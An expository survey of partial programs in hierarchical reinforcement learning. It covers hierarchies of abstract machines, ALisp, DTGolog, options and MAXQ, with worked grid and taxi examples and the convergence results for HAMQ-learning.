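# Partial programs that constrain agent behavior: hierarchies of abstract machines, ALisp and DTGolog

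## Partial programs, choice points and the decision problems they apply to

A partial program specifies some of an agent's behavior and leaves other decisions open. At each open decision, the program lists the permitted options, and a learning or planning algorithm chooses among them, guided by a reward. The reward is a number that scores each step of what the agent does. Bodik (2011), in *A few synthesizers and their algorithms*, illustrates the idea with the computer opponent in a strategy game. The programmer writes an outline in which the opponent trains a few peasants, sends them out for wood and gold, and moves some of them to building barracks once there is enough wood. Learning fills in the details, such as which forest a peasant should walk to and by what route. Bodik's reason for this division is that programmers need months to write a decent opponent by hand, while machine learning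 without an outline cannot cope with the number of situations the game can produce.

Designers use partial programs to reduce what an agent has to learn or compute. They can also use them to keep its behavior within bounds known in advance, since an agent limited to the listed continuations will never do certain things, whatever it learns. In most of the early research, the argument for partial programs was speed, and the bounds were a by-product.

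### States, rewards and Q-learning

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, use a maze of about 3,600 states as their running example. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes the intended way 80 percent of the time and slips at a right angle the other 20 percent. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5.

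A reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Parr and Russell set γ to 0.999, which means a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. (Some authors let it assign probabilities to actions, but in a finite MDP with discounting there is always a best policy that needs no randomness.) The value function V(s) of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy from there. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

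Q\*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Whoever has Q\* has an optimal policy too: in each state, take the action with the largest Q-value. If T and R are known, a planner can solve these equations directly. If they are not, the agent has to learn from experience, and that is the subject of reinforcement learning. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his Cambridge thesis *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent updates one entry:

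Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest transition, and the step size α sets how much of that difference to close. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to Q\*. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the original problem, without a program, is called flat learning.

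An MDP assumes that every action takes one time step. "Walk to the forest" does not. The semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, drops the assumption: its transition function gives a joint probability for the next state and for the number of steps k that the action lasts. Andre and Russell, in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it this way and make the discount depend on the action, because a long action pushes everything after it further into the future. Q-learning carries over with two changes. The reward r becomes R, the total discounted reward collected while the action ran, and γ becomes γᵏ:

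Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γᵏ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

With k = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning again.

### Choice points, completions and joint states

A choice point is a place where a partial program allows several continuations without prescribing one. A completion is a rule that specifies which option to take at every choice point the agent can reach. Combining a partial program with a completion gives an ordinary program with no choices left open.

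The options at a choice point can be single moves, subroutines, or values for a subroutine's argument, such as which forest a peasant should go to. The program may run for hundreds of steps between one choice point and the next, and the learner treats all of those steps as one action of variable length. This is why the learning problem is modeled as an SMDP.

The right choice can depend on more than the surroundings. A peasant at a crossroads should turn one way if it is going to the mine and another way if it is carrying wood home, though the crossroads looks the same. A completion therefore has to base its choices on the joint state, which combines the state of the environment with the state of the running program: where the agent is in the code, what its variables hold, and which subroutines are waiting for others to return. Russell, in *Life*, a 2013 conference talk, points out that "while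 navigating to (x, y)" is internal to the agent rather than a fact about the world, yet it makes the decision much simpler. Moving closer to (x, y) is usually a good idea, and that rule can't be stated in terms of the external state alone.

One choice point in a program usually stands for many decisions, because the agent can reach it in many joint states. Parr and Russell note that many pairings of program state and environment state can never occur, and that the difficulty of the remaining problem depends on the number of joint states that offer a choice. If there are n such joint states, with m₁, m₂, … mₙ options, then there are m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ deterministic completions.

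The policy space is the set of policies the agent can end up with. For flat learning it contains every policy, and for a partial program it is the set of completions. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a policy hierarchically optimal if it is the best among all policies consistent with the partial program. A completion need not be a policy in the plain sense of one action per environment state, since the peasant at the crossroads does different things in the same place. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, make the same observation about extended actions, where what the agent does now depends on which activity it is in the middle of, and therefore on its history. This extra freedom never raises the best achievable value when the agent can see the whole state, because some memoryless policy is already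 optimal, but it does change which behaviors a designer can describe in a short program.

### A three-by-three grid

In this example, an agent moves through a grid of nine squares with the goal in the bottom right corner. Each step takes it one square up, down, left or right. Moves always succeed, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

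The agent has to choose among 4 actions in each of 8 squares, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies. Parr and Russell mention the program "repeatedly choose right or down" as about the simplest constraint one could write. It has a single choice point with two options, and the agent can reach it in any of the 8 squares, so 2⁸ = 256 completions remain.

Of the 65,536 policies, 16 are optimal from every square, and all 16 are among the 256 because every shortest route to the bottom right corner uses only moves right and down. These policies go down in the two non-goal squares of the right-hand column, right in the two non-goal squares of the bottom row, and either right or down in each of the other four. From the top left corner, each takes four moves and has value 0.9³ = 0.729.

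The count of policies overstates the gain, however, because Q-learning fills in a table instead of trying policies one by one, and the table has only shrunk by half, from 32 entries to 16. The larger saving is in exploration. An untrained agent that moves at random in all four directions needs 27 moves on average to first reach the goal from the top left corner, while one that picks at random between right and down needs 5.5. Every reward is zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the time early learning takes depends mostly on how long the agent wanders before then.

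Adding walls to the grid can make the goal unreachable under the program "repeatedly choose right or down". Suppose one wall separates the top row from the middle row except in the right-hand column, and another separates the middle row from the bottom row except in the left-hand column. The path from the top left corner to the goal then runs right along the top row, down, left along the middle row, down, and right along the bottom row. It takes eight moves and is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Under the program, the agent can get no further than the right-hand end of the middle row, because it needs to move left and the program does not include that move. None of the 256 completions reaches the goal from any square in the top row, however long the agent trains. The learner will still converge to the best completion, but that completion will also fail from the top row.

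The same restriction also lets the designer bound the agent's behavior. Whatever the reward function, and however badly learning goes, the agent never selects up or left. In the grid as described, it therefore never returns to a row it has left. But if moves slip as they do in Parr and Russell's maze, an agent that selects right will sometimes end up a square higher, so it may return to a row it has left even though it still never selects up or left. A partial program directly limits the actions the agent attempts, so a claim about where the agent will be also requires some knowledge of the environment.

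On the grid without inner walls, a slightly richer program illustrates the SMDP: "choose right or down, then keep moving that way until the edge of the grid stops you". An agent that starts in the top left corner now makes decisions in only three squares: the top left, the top right and the bottom left. That leaves 2³ = 8 completions, 4 of which reach the goal. Choosing right at the start takes two steps and brings no reward, so the value of what follows is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81. Choosing down in the top right corner takes two more steps and is worth 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step. The Q-value of right at the start is therefore 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729, the same as before, but the agent makes two decisions on the way to the goal instead of four. This program also keeps the agent out of the center square, which is useful if the center holds something fragile but a drawback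 if it holds something worth collecting.

### Between programming and reward specification

An engineer can write an agent's controller by hand, or write a reward function and let the agent work out the controller. Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues present their language DTGolog as a combination of the two in *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus*. Some routines are easy to code but tedious to plan, while some decisions are hard to code even though it is easy to say what would count as success. A designer often knows the general shape of a good policy but not the details. They acknowledge that the program may not allow for optimal behavior, and the walled grid is a small example of this.

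Fully specified programs and standard MDPs are both special cases of partial programs. A program with no choice points has exactly one completion, so there is nothing to learn. At the other extreme, Russell writes the standard MDP for a resource-gathering game as a program of a few lines, an endless loop around a single choice among the seven primitive actions (four directions, wait, pick up, drop off), whose completions are all the possible policies.

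A designer can choose how much of the program to specify, even within the same environment. Andre and Russell wrote two programs for a simulated robot that delivers mail and patrols a building. One leaves the route and the order of the patrol to learning. The other is nearly complete and leaves open only how fast to travel during each activity. Boutilier and colleagues hold that an intermediate amount of specification is often the most useful for programming robots, based on their experience with an office delivery robot. This seems plausible beyond that case, but the best amount must depend on how much the designer knows. In the walled grid, a designer whose program was two words short would have been better off with no program.

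### Where the idea came from

The term "partial program" comes from work in logic. Genesereth and Hsu published a paper on partial programs in 1991, and Hsu's *Synthesizing efficient agents from partial programs* (1991) describes them as a way to specify an agent's behavior bit by bit. Her agents had no rewards or probabilities. To run an arbitrary partial program, the agent had to prove theorems about what to do next, which can take impossibly long, so she gave an algorithm that compiles a restricted class of partial programs into finite agents that decide within a bounded time.

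The layered controller came from robotics, where Brooks designed mobile robots in the 1980s around layers of simple behaviors. Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs steer an agent by a ranked list of condition-action rules. Parr and Russell remark that in both approaches the designer specifies the agent completely. They describe their own three-level maze controller as close to Brooks's style, but with choice points in place of fixed decisions.

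Planning research provided evidence that hierarchy helps. Hierarchical task network planners use a library that describes how to break large activities into smaller ones. According to Parr and Russell, these planners can produce plans of tens of thousands of steps, while planners without a library manage tens. The hierarchical planners assumed that actions have predictable effects, and Parr and Russell wanted to use prior knowledge in a similar way in uncertain environments. Part of the mathematics already existed in control theory. Russell credits Forestier and Varaiya (1978) with an early form of the result that an MDP observed only when an extended activity ends is an SMDP.

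Golog, a programming language built on a logic of action, had nondeterministic choice among its basic constructs from the start, so its programs could leave decisions open. It controlled a museum tour-guide robot through more than 2,400 exhibits. But it could not represent chance or degrees of success, and its interpreter searched for any choices that let the program finish, without ranking them.

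Parr and Russell published hierarchies of abstract machines in 1997, in which the partial program is a set of finite-state machines that call one another. In his 1998 dissertation, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, Parr stresses that a machine describing an abstract strategy can be reused, with the agent refining it afresh for each new task. In 2000 two groups, apparently independently, criticized finite-state machines as too limited a notation. Andre and Russell compared replacing machines with a full programming language to replacing Boolean circuits with Java. They added parameters, interrupts and memory, and by 2002 had moved the approach into Lisp as ALisp. Boutilier and colleagues objected that earlier methods offered no tools for programming an agent, and extended Golog with probabilities and rewards. Their interpreter computes the open choices from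 a model of the environment, whereas Russell's group at Berkeley concentrated on agents that learn them by trial and error.

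## How hierarchies of abstract machines and ALisp express partial programs

A hierarchy of abstract machines, or HAM, is a partial program that consists of finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of internal states and rules for passing from one to the next, and it is in exactly one of them at any time. Parr and Russell use four types of machine state:

- An action state executes one primitive action in the environment, such as a move north.
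- A call state starts another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state has several possible successors and leaves open which of them comes next.
- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to the call state that started it.

Each machine also has a start function, which determines its initial state, and a transition function, which determines its next state after an action or call ends. The next state depends on the current machine state and on some features of the environment at that point, and it can be partly random. If the environment is in state s and the machine is in an action state m with action a, the probability of moving to s′ and m′ is T(s, a, s′) × δ(m, s′, m′), where T is the transition function of the MDP and δ is that of the machine. At a choice state, only the machine state changes.

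A HAM consists of an initial machine, where execution begins, and every machine reachable from it through calls. Parr and Russell also require the call graph to be a tree, so no machine has more than one caller, and two machines that need the same subroutine each get their own copy. This preserves the Markov property, because the machine state alone then identifies the whole chain of callers. Suppose instead that a single machine for backing away from obstacles had two callers, one for traveling east and one for traveling north. After it stopped, the agent should continue east in one case and north in the other, but the machine state would be the same in both. The rule also excludes machines that call themselves, directly or through others, because they would need infinitely many copies.

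### The hallway machine

Parr and Russell's program for a maze of hallways with obstacles has three levels. The top machine is little more than one choice state, where the agent picks one of the four compass directions. The second level has four hallway machines, one per direction. Each has a choice state with four strategies for getting past an obstacle, and the machines at the bottom level carry out these strategies with primitive moves.

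The agent begins in the top left corner of the maze with the top machine in control. Its simulated long-range sonar detects large features such as intersections and the ends of hallways, and its simulated short-range sonar detects obstacles in the four adjacent squares. The long-range sonar detects a wall to the north, so the top machine cannot call the northward machine. Suppose the agent picks east. The eastward machine moves it along the hallway until the short-range sonar detects an obstacle ahead, and then enters its choice state. In Parr and Russell's simplified diagram, this state has two options. One calls a back-off machine, which moves the agent away from the obstacle and then forward again until it meets the next one. The other calls a follow-wall machine, which moves the agent along the obstacle to try to get around it.

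The follow-wall machine is very simple but gets stuck on obstacles that are concave in the direction of travel. The back-off machine can get around any obstacle in this maze, but it wastes time on those that don't require it. The designer does not have to know which obstacles require backing off. The fixed parts of the program respond only to the sonars, but Parr and Russell assume that the agent can observe its complete state. A completion can therefore use wall-following at one obstacle and backing off at another, even if the two produce the same sonar readings.

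The eastward machine stops when the agent reaches an intersection or the end of the hallway. The top machine gets control back only at these places, so no completion lets the agent turn around halfway along a hallway and try a different direction.

### Programmable HAMs

Plain HAMs become unwieldy when a rule has to apply throughout a program. Andre and Russell show this with the 38,400-state Deliver-Patrol world, the simulated building with the mail robot. Mail appears in one place, and smaller rewards occasionally appear at four others. The robot has to recharge its battery before it runs out and clean its camera lens before it crashes into something. It also has to choose between fast moves, which risk collisions, and slow ones, which delay rewards.

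The robot's lens can get dirty at any moment. In a plain HAM, the designer has to add the rule "if the lens is dirty, clean it" after every state of every machine. Each copy of the rule needs its own cleaning state, because a finite-state machine has no other way to record where to continue afterwards. This rule alone roughly doubles the number of action states, and the low-battery rule has to be added throughout the machines as well.

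Andre and Russell's extended language, Programmable HAMs, has interrupts for this purpose. The programmer attaches a condition and a handler to a call, and the condition stays in force until the called subroutine returns, even while it calls others. In the Deliver-Patrol program, the root machine contains the interrupt for the lens, so whenever the lens gets dirty, the robot cleans it and then resumes what it was doing. The programmer writes this rule once, and it holds under every completion. In the plain HAM, missing one insertion would leave a part of the program where the robot keeps driving with a dirty lens.

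An abort is like an interrupt, except that the robot does not resume the subroutine. Control passes instead to a handler in the routine that called the subroutine. For example, a low battery aborts the current activity, while new mail only interrupts the patrol.

Programmable HAMs also have parameters. The building's rooms are all five squares by five and similar, so in a plain HAM one machine for crossing a room from north to south works in every room. But the designer needs another machine for south to north, another for east to west, and so on. With parameters, one routine that takes the door and the speed as arguments covers all of these cases.

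Memory variables store values for later use. For example, the delivery routine copies a value that the navigation routine stored and later passes it back to the navigation routine as an argument. Each variable has a finite set of possible values.

A plain HAM can reproduce all of these features by having a separate state for every combination of memory contents, interrupt and abort contexts, and parameter settings. Andre and Russell give the number of additional states as |V(Z) × C × Θ|, where V(Z), C and Θ are the sets of possible values for each, in that order. This number grows quickly, and a program with four directions, two speeds, one yes-or-no memory variable and one interrupt that is either active or not already has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.

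| World | Plain HAM | Programmable HAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver-Patrol | 63 machines | 9 machines |
| Parr and Russell's maze | 37 machines | 7 machines |

Many of the 63 machines also have significantly more states than their counterparts among the 9. Both comparisons come from the designers of the new language, and the number of machines is a crude measure of how hard a program is to write. But there is little doubt about the direction of the difference, since the formula implies that the gap grows with each feature a program uses.

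Equivalent HAM and ALisp programs allow the same behavior, have the same number of choice points and, according to Andre and Russell, speed up Q-learning equally. In practice, the languages differ in how much the designer has to write and check. Parameters can also help a learned skill carry over, because decisions inside a suitably parameterized routine no longer depend on which routine called it.

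### ALisp and the taxi program

ALisp is Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, with a few extra constructs, and it adds recursion and complex data structures to the features of Programmable HAMs. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, use these:

- `(action label a)` executes the primitive action `a` in the environment.
- `(call label f x)` runs the subroutine `f` with argument `x`.
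- `(choose-arg options)` stands in place of an argument and leaves its value open.
- `(with-choice label (d options) body)` leaves the value of `d` open and then runs `body` with the selected value.
- `(get-state)` returns the current state of the environment, which ordinary Lisp code can then inspect.

The labels only name places in the program. Everything else, including loops, tests and variables, is plain Lisp. The public code repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning* contains both ALisp and Concurrent ALisp, a version for agents that carry out several activities at once.

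Marthi and colleagues' main example is a taxi on a grid. Each passenger has a starting square, a destination and a level of generosity. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up and drop off, and its moves sometimes fail. Every time step has a fixed penalty, and a successful dropoff earns a reward that depends on the passenger's generosity. After a dropoff, either the episode ends or a new set of passengers appears and the taxi stays where it is. The program below closely follows theirs, with different names and one helper function written out.

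```
(defun taxi ()
  (loop until (episode-over) do
    (call SERVE serve)))

(defun serve ()
  (call FETCH fetch (choose-arg (waiting-passengers)))
  (call DELIVER deliver (passenger-on-board)))

(defun fetch (p)
  (call TO-START drive (start-of p))
  (action PICK 'pickup))

(defun deliver (p)
  (call TO-END drive (destination-of p))
  (action DROP 'dropoff))

(defun drive (target)
  (loop until (equal target (taxi-position)) do
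    (with-choice DIR (d '(N S E W))
      (action MOVE d))))

(defun taxi-position ()
  (position-of (get-state)))
```

The program has two choice points. The one in `serve` determines which passenger to fetch, and the one in `drive` determines which way to move. The following run uses a three-by-three grid, with squares written as (column, row) and counted from the bottom left. The taxi starts at (2,2). Ann is waiting at (1,2) and wants to go to (1,3). Bob is waiting at (3,3) and wants to go to (3,1). At each choice, the joint state combines the second and third columns of the table.

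| Choice | Environment | Place in the program and call stack | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | taxi at (2,2), Ann and Bob waiting | `choose-arg`; `taxi` → `serve` | Ann |
| 2 | taxi at (2,2), Ann and Bob waiting | `DIR`; `taxi` → `serve` → `fetch` Ann → `drive` to (1,2) | west |
| 3 | taxi at (1,2), Ann on board, Bob waiting | `DIR`; `taxi` → `serve` → `deliver` Ann → `drive` to (1,3) | north, but the move fails |
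| 4 | taxi at (1,2), Ann on board, Bob waiting | `DIR`; `taxi` → `serve` → `deliver` Ann → `drive` to (1,3) | north |

After choice 2 the taxi arrives at Ann's square and `drive` returns. `fetch` executes the pickup and returns, and `serve` calls `deliver`, which calls `drive` with a new target. None of these steps involves a choice. After choice 4 the taxi is at (1,3), `drive` returns and `deliver` executes the dropoff. If the episode continues, the next choice is again `choose-arg`, with new passengers and the taxi at (1,3).

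The environment is the same at choices 1 and 2, but the agent is deciding different things. If it had selected Bob at choice 1, the environment at choice 2 would still be the same, but the stack would contain `drive` to (3,3), and the good moves would be north and east instead of west. At choices 3 and 4 the joint state is the same. A completion is a function of the joint state, so it has to prescribe the same move both times.

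Every completion of this program attempts pickups only in the selected passenger's starting square and dropoffs only at that passenger's destination. The taxi also cannot abandon Ann for Bob on the way. This restriction does little harm in Marthi and colleagues' environment, because new passengers appear only after a dropoff. If they could appear at any time, the program would prevent the taxi from diverting to a nearby passenger who pays more.

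The program allows bad driving. A completion can send the taxi back and forth between two squares forever, in which case `drive` never returns. Marthi and colleagues exclude such completions by considering only those that end with probability 1. In one variant of their example, some squares are cliffs, and entering one brings a large penalty and ends the episode. They had to change the program so that it stops there too, presumably because `drive` would otherwise keep looping toward a target that the taxi can no longer reach. Only the penalty still discourages the taxi from heading for a cliff. A designer could prevent the taxi from choosing to enter one, whatever the agent learns, by replacing the list of four directions in `drive` with a function that omits any direction leading onto a cliff. A failed move might still take the taxi onto a cliff, depending on how moves fail.

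The program also doesn't need the tree rule. Both `fetch` and `deliver` call `drive`, and the call stack, which is part of the joint state, records which of them is waiting. A direct translation into a plain HAM for Ann and Bob would have separate machines for driving to Ann, driving to Bob, and driving whoever is on board to their destination.

### Options and MAXQ

Two other languages for hierarchical reinforcement learning date from the same years. Sutton and colleagues define an option as an extended action with a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of ending in each state, and an initiation set of states where the agent can start it. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, the termination condition is met when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states in which a door is present.

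In the taxi world, driving to (1,2) could be an option that can start anywhere, ends at (1,2), and has a policy that lists a direction for every square. The designer usually supplies that policy, so the moves that the ALisp program leaves open are fixed in advance. The agent chooses only which option to take whenever the previous one ends.

Options can add to an agent's choices without restricting them. Sutton and colleagues use a grid of four rooms with two options per room, each of which takes the agent to one of the room's two exits. When the goal is in the middle of a room, planning with these options alone cannot fully solve the task, because they lead only to the exits. If the primitive moves are also available, the agent can reach the goal as efficiently as it could without options, but then the options don't limit its behavior. A designer who wants limits has to remove the primitive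 moves.

Sutton and colleagues also show how an agent can learn an option's policy. The designer assigns a value to each state where the option may end, such as 1 for the intended exit of a room and 0 for every other way out, and Q-learning finds a policy that does well by these values. Their agent also interrupts an option when it estimates that switching would be better. In Programmable HAMs, the programmer writes the rules for interrupting, such as the one that makes the mail robot clean its lens.

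Dietterich introduced MAXQ in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ builds a hierarchy out of tasks with local goals. Each subtask has a termination condition, a set of actions (primitive ones or other subtasks), and a pseudo-reward, which is an extra reward used only to learn that subtask. The pseudo-reward depends on the state in which the subtask ends, and is typically zero for the intended end states and negative for the others. For a taxi with one passenger, Dietterich defines the subtasks Root, Get, Put and Navigate, which takes the target as a parameter. Get and Put share a single Navigate subtask, which is allowed because the hierarchy only has to be free of cycles.

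Dietterich's Get subtask has Navigate and the pickup action as its permitted actions, in no particular order. The agent has to learn to drive to the passenger first, and his reward function includes a penalty of 10 for pickups in the wrong place. In the ALisp program, the two lines in `fetch` are ordered so that the agent drives to the passenger first. A MAXQ designer could get a similar effect by making the set of permitted actions depend on the state, which the definition allows. But a MAXQ subtask has no program counter or variables of its own, only its parameters and the state of the environment, so a designer can't just write "do this, then that".

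Andre and Russell credit Parr with the result that HAMs can do everything options can. A machine can encode an option without choice states, using action states for the option's policy and transitions to a stop state for its termination condition. A machine can be translated into an option only after learning has filled in its choices, because an option cannot represent a choice that is still open. The finished machine then behaves like an option whose decisions depend on its history.

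According to Andre and Russell, MAXQ programs are easy to write as Programmable HAMs but not as plain HAMs, because MAXQ has parameters. They add that the abort mechanism can directly implement Nilsson's ranked condition-action rules. Writing a MAXQ program as a Programmable HAM preserves which subroutines can call which, but HAM notation has no counterpart to MAXQ's pseudo-rewards. Parr and Russell believed that designers could build subgoals into HAMs, but left this for later work.

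Dietterich acknowledges that options and HAMs can define a subtask by a course of action or an amount of effort, such as "follow this wall for a while", when there is no particular goal state. MAXQ requires the designer to guess how desirable each possible end state is, and a poor guess can make the whole policy worse, but each subtask then has a goal that the learner tries to reach. A subroutine in a HAM or in ALisp has only its code and the overall reward, and its name has no effect on learning. Andre and Russell's mail robot, for example, learned to use its navigation routine to stay where it was.

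## What is proved about learning the open choices

A subroutine in a HAM has no goal of its own, so a learning agent can judge its choices only by the overall reward. Parr and Russell proved that, under certain conditions, an agent learning from this reward by trial and error will find the best completion of its program. They merge the program and the environment into one decision problem, remove every state in which the agent has nothing to decide, and apply Q-learning to the rest. Their 1997 paper only sketches the proofs, which Parr worked out in his dissertation.

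### Merging the program with the environment

Running a hierarchy of machines H in an MDP M induces a process, H∘M, with one state for each pair (s, m) of an environment state and a machine state. Time passes only in action states, where the reward comes from M and the discount is γ. Choices, calls and returns change only m and have reward 0 and discount 1, so a long chain of calls and returns does not reduce the value of later rewards. Because the discount varies, Parr's dissertation treats H∘M as an SMDP, although the shorter paper describes it as an MDP.

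H∘M has the Markov property for any H and M because, under the tree rule for calls, m also identifies the caller that regains control at a stop state.

Parr and Russell also show that an optimal policy for H∘M is the best policy for M among those consistent with H. The agent can influence H∘M only at choice states, so a policy for H∘M is a completion of the program. The internal steps add no reward and no discount, so a completion has the same value in H∘M as when the agent runs it in M.

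H∘M can be much larger than M. Parr and Russell's main theorem is that there is an equivalent SMDP, reduce(H∘M), whose states are only the choice points, meaning the pairs (s, m) in which m is a choice state. Parr's proof removes the other states one at a time. Suppose x is a state without a choice. A process that enters x may stay there for a while, but eventually it moves on to some other state y. So x can go if the probability of moving from any remaining state w to y under option o becomes

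P′(w, o, y) = P(w, o, y) + P(w, o, x) P(x, y) / (1 − P(x, x))

The division accounts for the repeated visits to x before the process leaves. Parr adjusts the rewards and discounts to match, so that the remaining states keep their values, and repeats the step until only choice points are left. The method requires every stretch of the program without choices to end eventually, because a machine that moved back and forth forever would put the process in a cycle with no exit.

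In the richer program for the three-by-three grid, the agent keeps moving in the chosen direction until it reaches the edge. The program is a single machine with one choice state and two action states, so the 8 squares besides the goal give 24 pairs of square and machine state. An agent that starts in the top left corner can reach 13 of these pairs, and the reduced problem keeps only the 3 that are choice points. Choosing "right" in the top right corner runs the agent into the wall and returns it to the same choice point with a discount of 0.9.

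For the much larger Deliver-Patrol world, Andre and Russell report 7,816 choice points, compared with 38,400 states in the original MDP. The table the agent has to learn shrinks from 307,200 entries to 15,800 because there are fewer states and about two options per choice point instead of eight actions per state.

Parr and Russell stress that the value of a solution to the reduced problem equals the expected value of running the completed program in M. Methods that merge similar states to save space usually lack this property, because they solve a problem that only approximates the original. If the designer knows M, a planner can solve the reduced problem directly.

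### Learning at the choice points

Usually the agent does not know M. HAMQ-learning, Parr and Russell's algorithm for this case, applies Q-learning to the reduced problem without ever constructing it. The agent runs the program and keeps a table with one estimate Q(w, o) for each choice point w and option o. It also keeps two running totals, the reward R and the discount G since the last choice, which start at 0 and 1. After each time step with reward r, it updates them:

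R ← R + G × r, and then G ← γ × G

Calls, returns and other internal steps leave both totals alone. When the agent arrives at the next choice point w′, it updates the entry for its previous choice and resets the totals:

Q(w, o) ← Q(w, o) + α [ R + G max_o′ Q(w′, o′) − Q(w, o) ]

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent takes three steps with a reward of −1 each, and its best estimate at the next choice point is 10. R goes from −1 to −1.9 to −2.71, while G goes from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729. The target is −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. If the old estimate was 2 and α is 0.5, the new one is 3.29.

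The next choice point may be in a different machine, so a choice near the end of a subroutine gets credit or blame for what happens after the subroutine returns.

Parr and Russell proved that HAMQ-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal choice at every choice point, and Andre and Russell proved the same for Programmable HAMs. On average, the target in the update equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the reduced problem. Replacing every estimate in the table with its right-hand side shrinks the largest error by a constant factor, because the discount multiplies any error in the estimated value of what comes next. The update moves each estimate only a small step toward its target, which averages out the noise in individual targets. Parr's proof adapts the 1994 proof by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh for ordinary Q-learning.

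The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The joint problem must be finite. ALisp allows recursion, so a program can build up ever deeper call stacks, each of which is a new joint state. An agent that keeps meeting new joint states may never return to any of them often enough to learn what to do there.
- The agent must go on trying every option at every choice point forever. Otherwise an option that turned out badly by chance on its only trial could keep its low estimate for good.
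- The step size α must shrink, but not too fast. The step sizes for each entry must add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number, as they do for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29 percent of the error in the initial estimate remains forever, even if every target is exactly right. With a constant α, random outcomes keep moving the estimates around.
- The rewards must have finite variance, and the average discount from one choice point to the next must be below 1. The taxi program violates the second requirement, because the agent selects Ann and then a direction without acting in between. Parr notes that the result can be extended to such cases if no cycle is free of discounting. On such a cycle, each estimate would depend only on the others, and they could all agree on a value that is far too high.
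- The agent must observe the complete state. If two crossroads look the same but call for different turns, they share one entry in the table, and its value depends on how often the agent happens to visit each. According to Parr and Russell, HAMs still work in a partially observable environment if the agent is never in doubt about the true state at a choice point.
- The call graph must be a tree, or the joint state must include the call stack, as in ALisp. Otherwise the same choice can lead to different continuations for reasons the learner can't see.

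The theorem is about the estimates, and for the agent's behavior to become optimal too, the agent must gradually stop choosing at random while still trying every option infinitely often. It can do both by making random choices less and less often.

In a feudal hierarchy, a high-level agent sets goals and a low-level agent learns to reach them from its own reward. When both learn at once, the result of setting a goal changes as the low-level agent improves. Carvalho, Melo and Santos proved in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* that Q-learning at the high level still converges with probability 1, provided that the low-level policy converges. HAMQ-learning avoids the problem because the choice points of all levels belong to the same SMDP and only fixed code runs between one and the next, so the transition probabilities stay the same throughout learning.

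Dietterich objects that HAMQ-learning flattens the hierarchy. An agent that drives to the same square once to fetch a passenger and once to deliver one has to learn the route twice, because the call stacks differ.

### Three kinds of optimum

Suppose a robot has to get from a room to a goal outside it, and every step gives a reward of −1. The near door is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal. The far door is 4 steps from the robot and 3 from the goal. A side passage leads from the robot's position to the goal in 5 steps, but the program doesn't include it. The program has one subroutine for leaving the room by either door and another for walking to the goal.

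| Optimum | Route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | near door | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Hierarchical | far door | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Flat | side passage | 5 |

A policy is recursively optimal if each subroutine is the best for its own task, given the policies of the subroutines it calls. The first subroutine's task is to leave the room, so under a recursively optimal policy the robot takes the near door. HAMQ-learning finds the hierarchical optimum, the best policy the program allows, because its estimates inside the first subroutine account for the walk that follows. Under that policy the robot takes the far door. A recursively optimal policy can never beat the hierarchical optimum, since the program allows both. The hierarchical optimum can never beat the flat optimum, which is the best of all policies.

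MAXQ learns recursively optimal policies. Dietterich shows that the designer can make these policies hierarchically optimal too by choosing suitable pseudo-rewards. In this example, those are −10 for leaving by the near door and −3 for leaving by the far one. But a designer who knows these numbers has already solved the rest of the problem. Dean and Lin proposed a method that starts from guesses and corrects them by solving the hierarchical problem repeatedly. Dietterich points out that this is not always faster than solving the flat problem. In his own experiments he used a simpler rule, with 0 for good endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others.

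Ties are another difficulty. If both doors were 3 steps away, either would be recursively optimal, but the total would be 13 steps through one and 6 through the other. A caller's behavior would then depend on how its subroutine breaks ties, so Dietterich's convergence theorem requires a fixed order of preference among equally good actions.

Subtasks that are sensible on their own can also combine badly. Dietterich describes a robot with one subtask for leaving the left room and another for the right room. The second subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door and repeats the trip forever.

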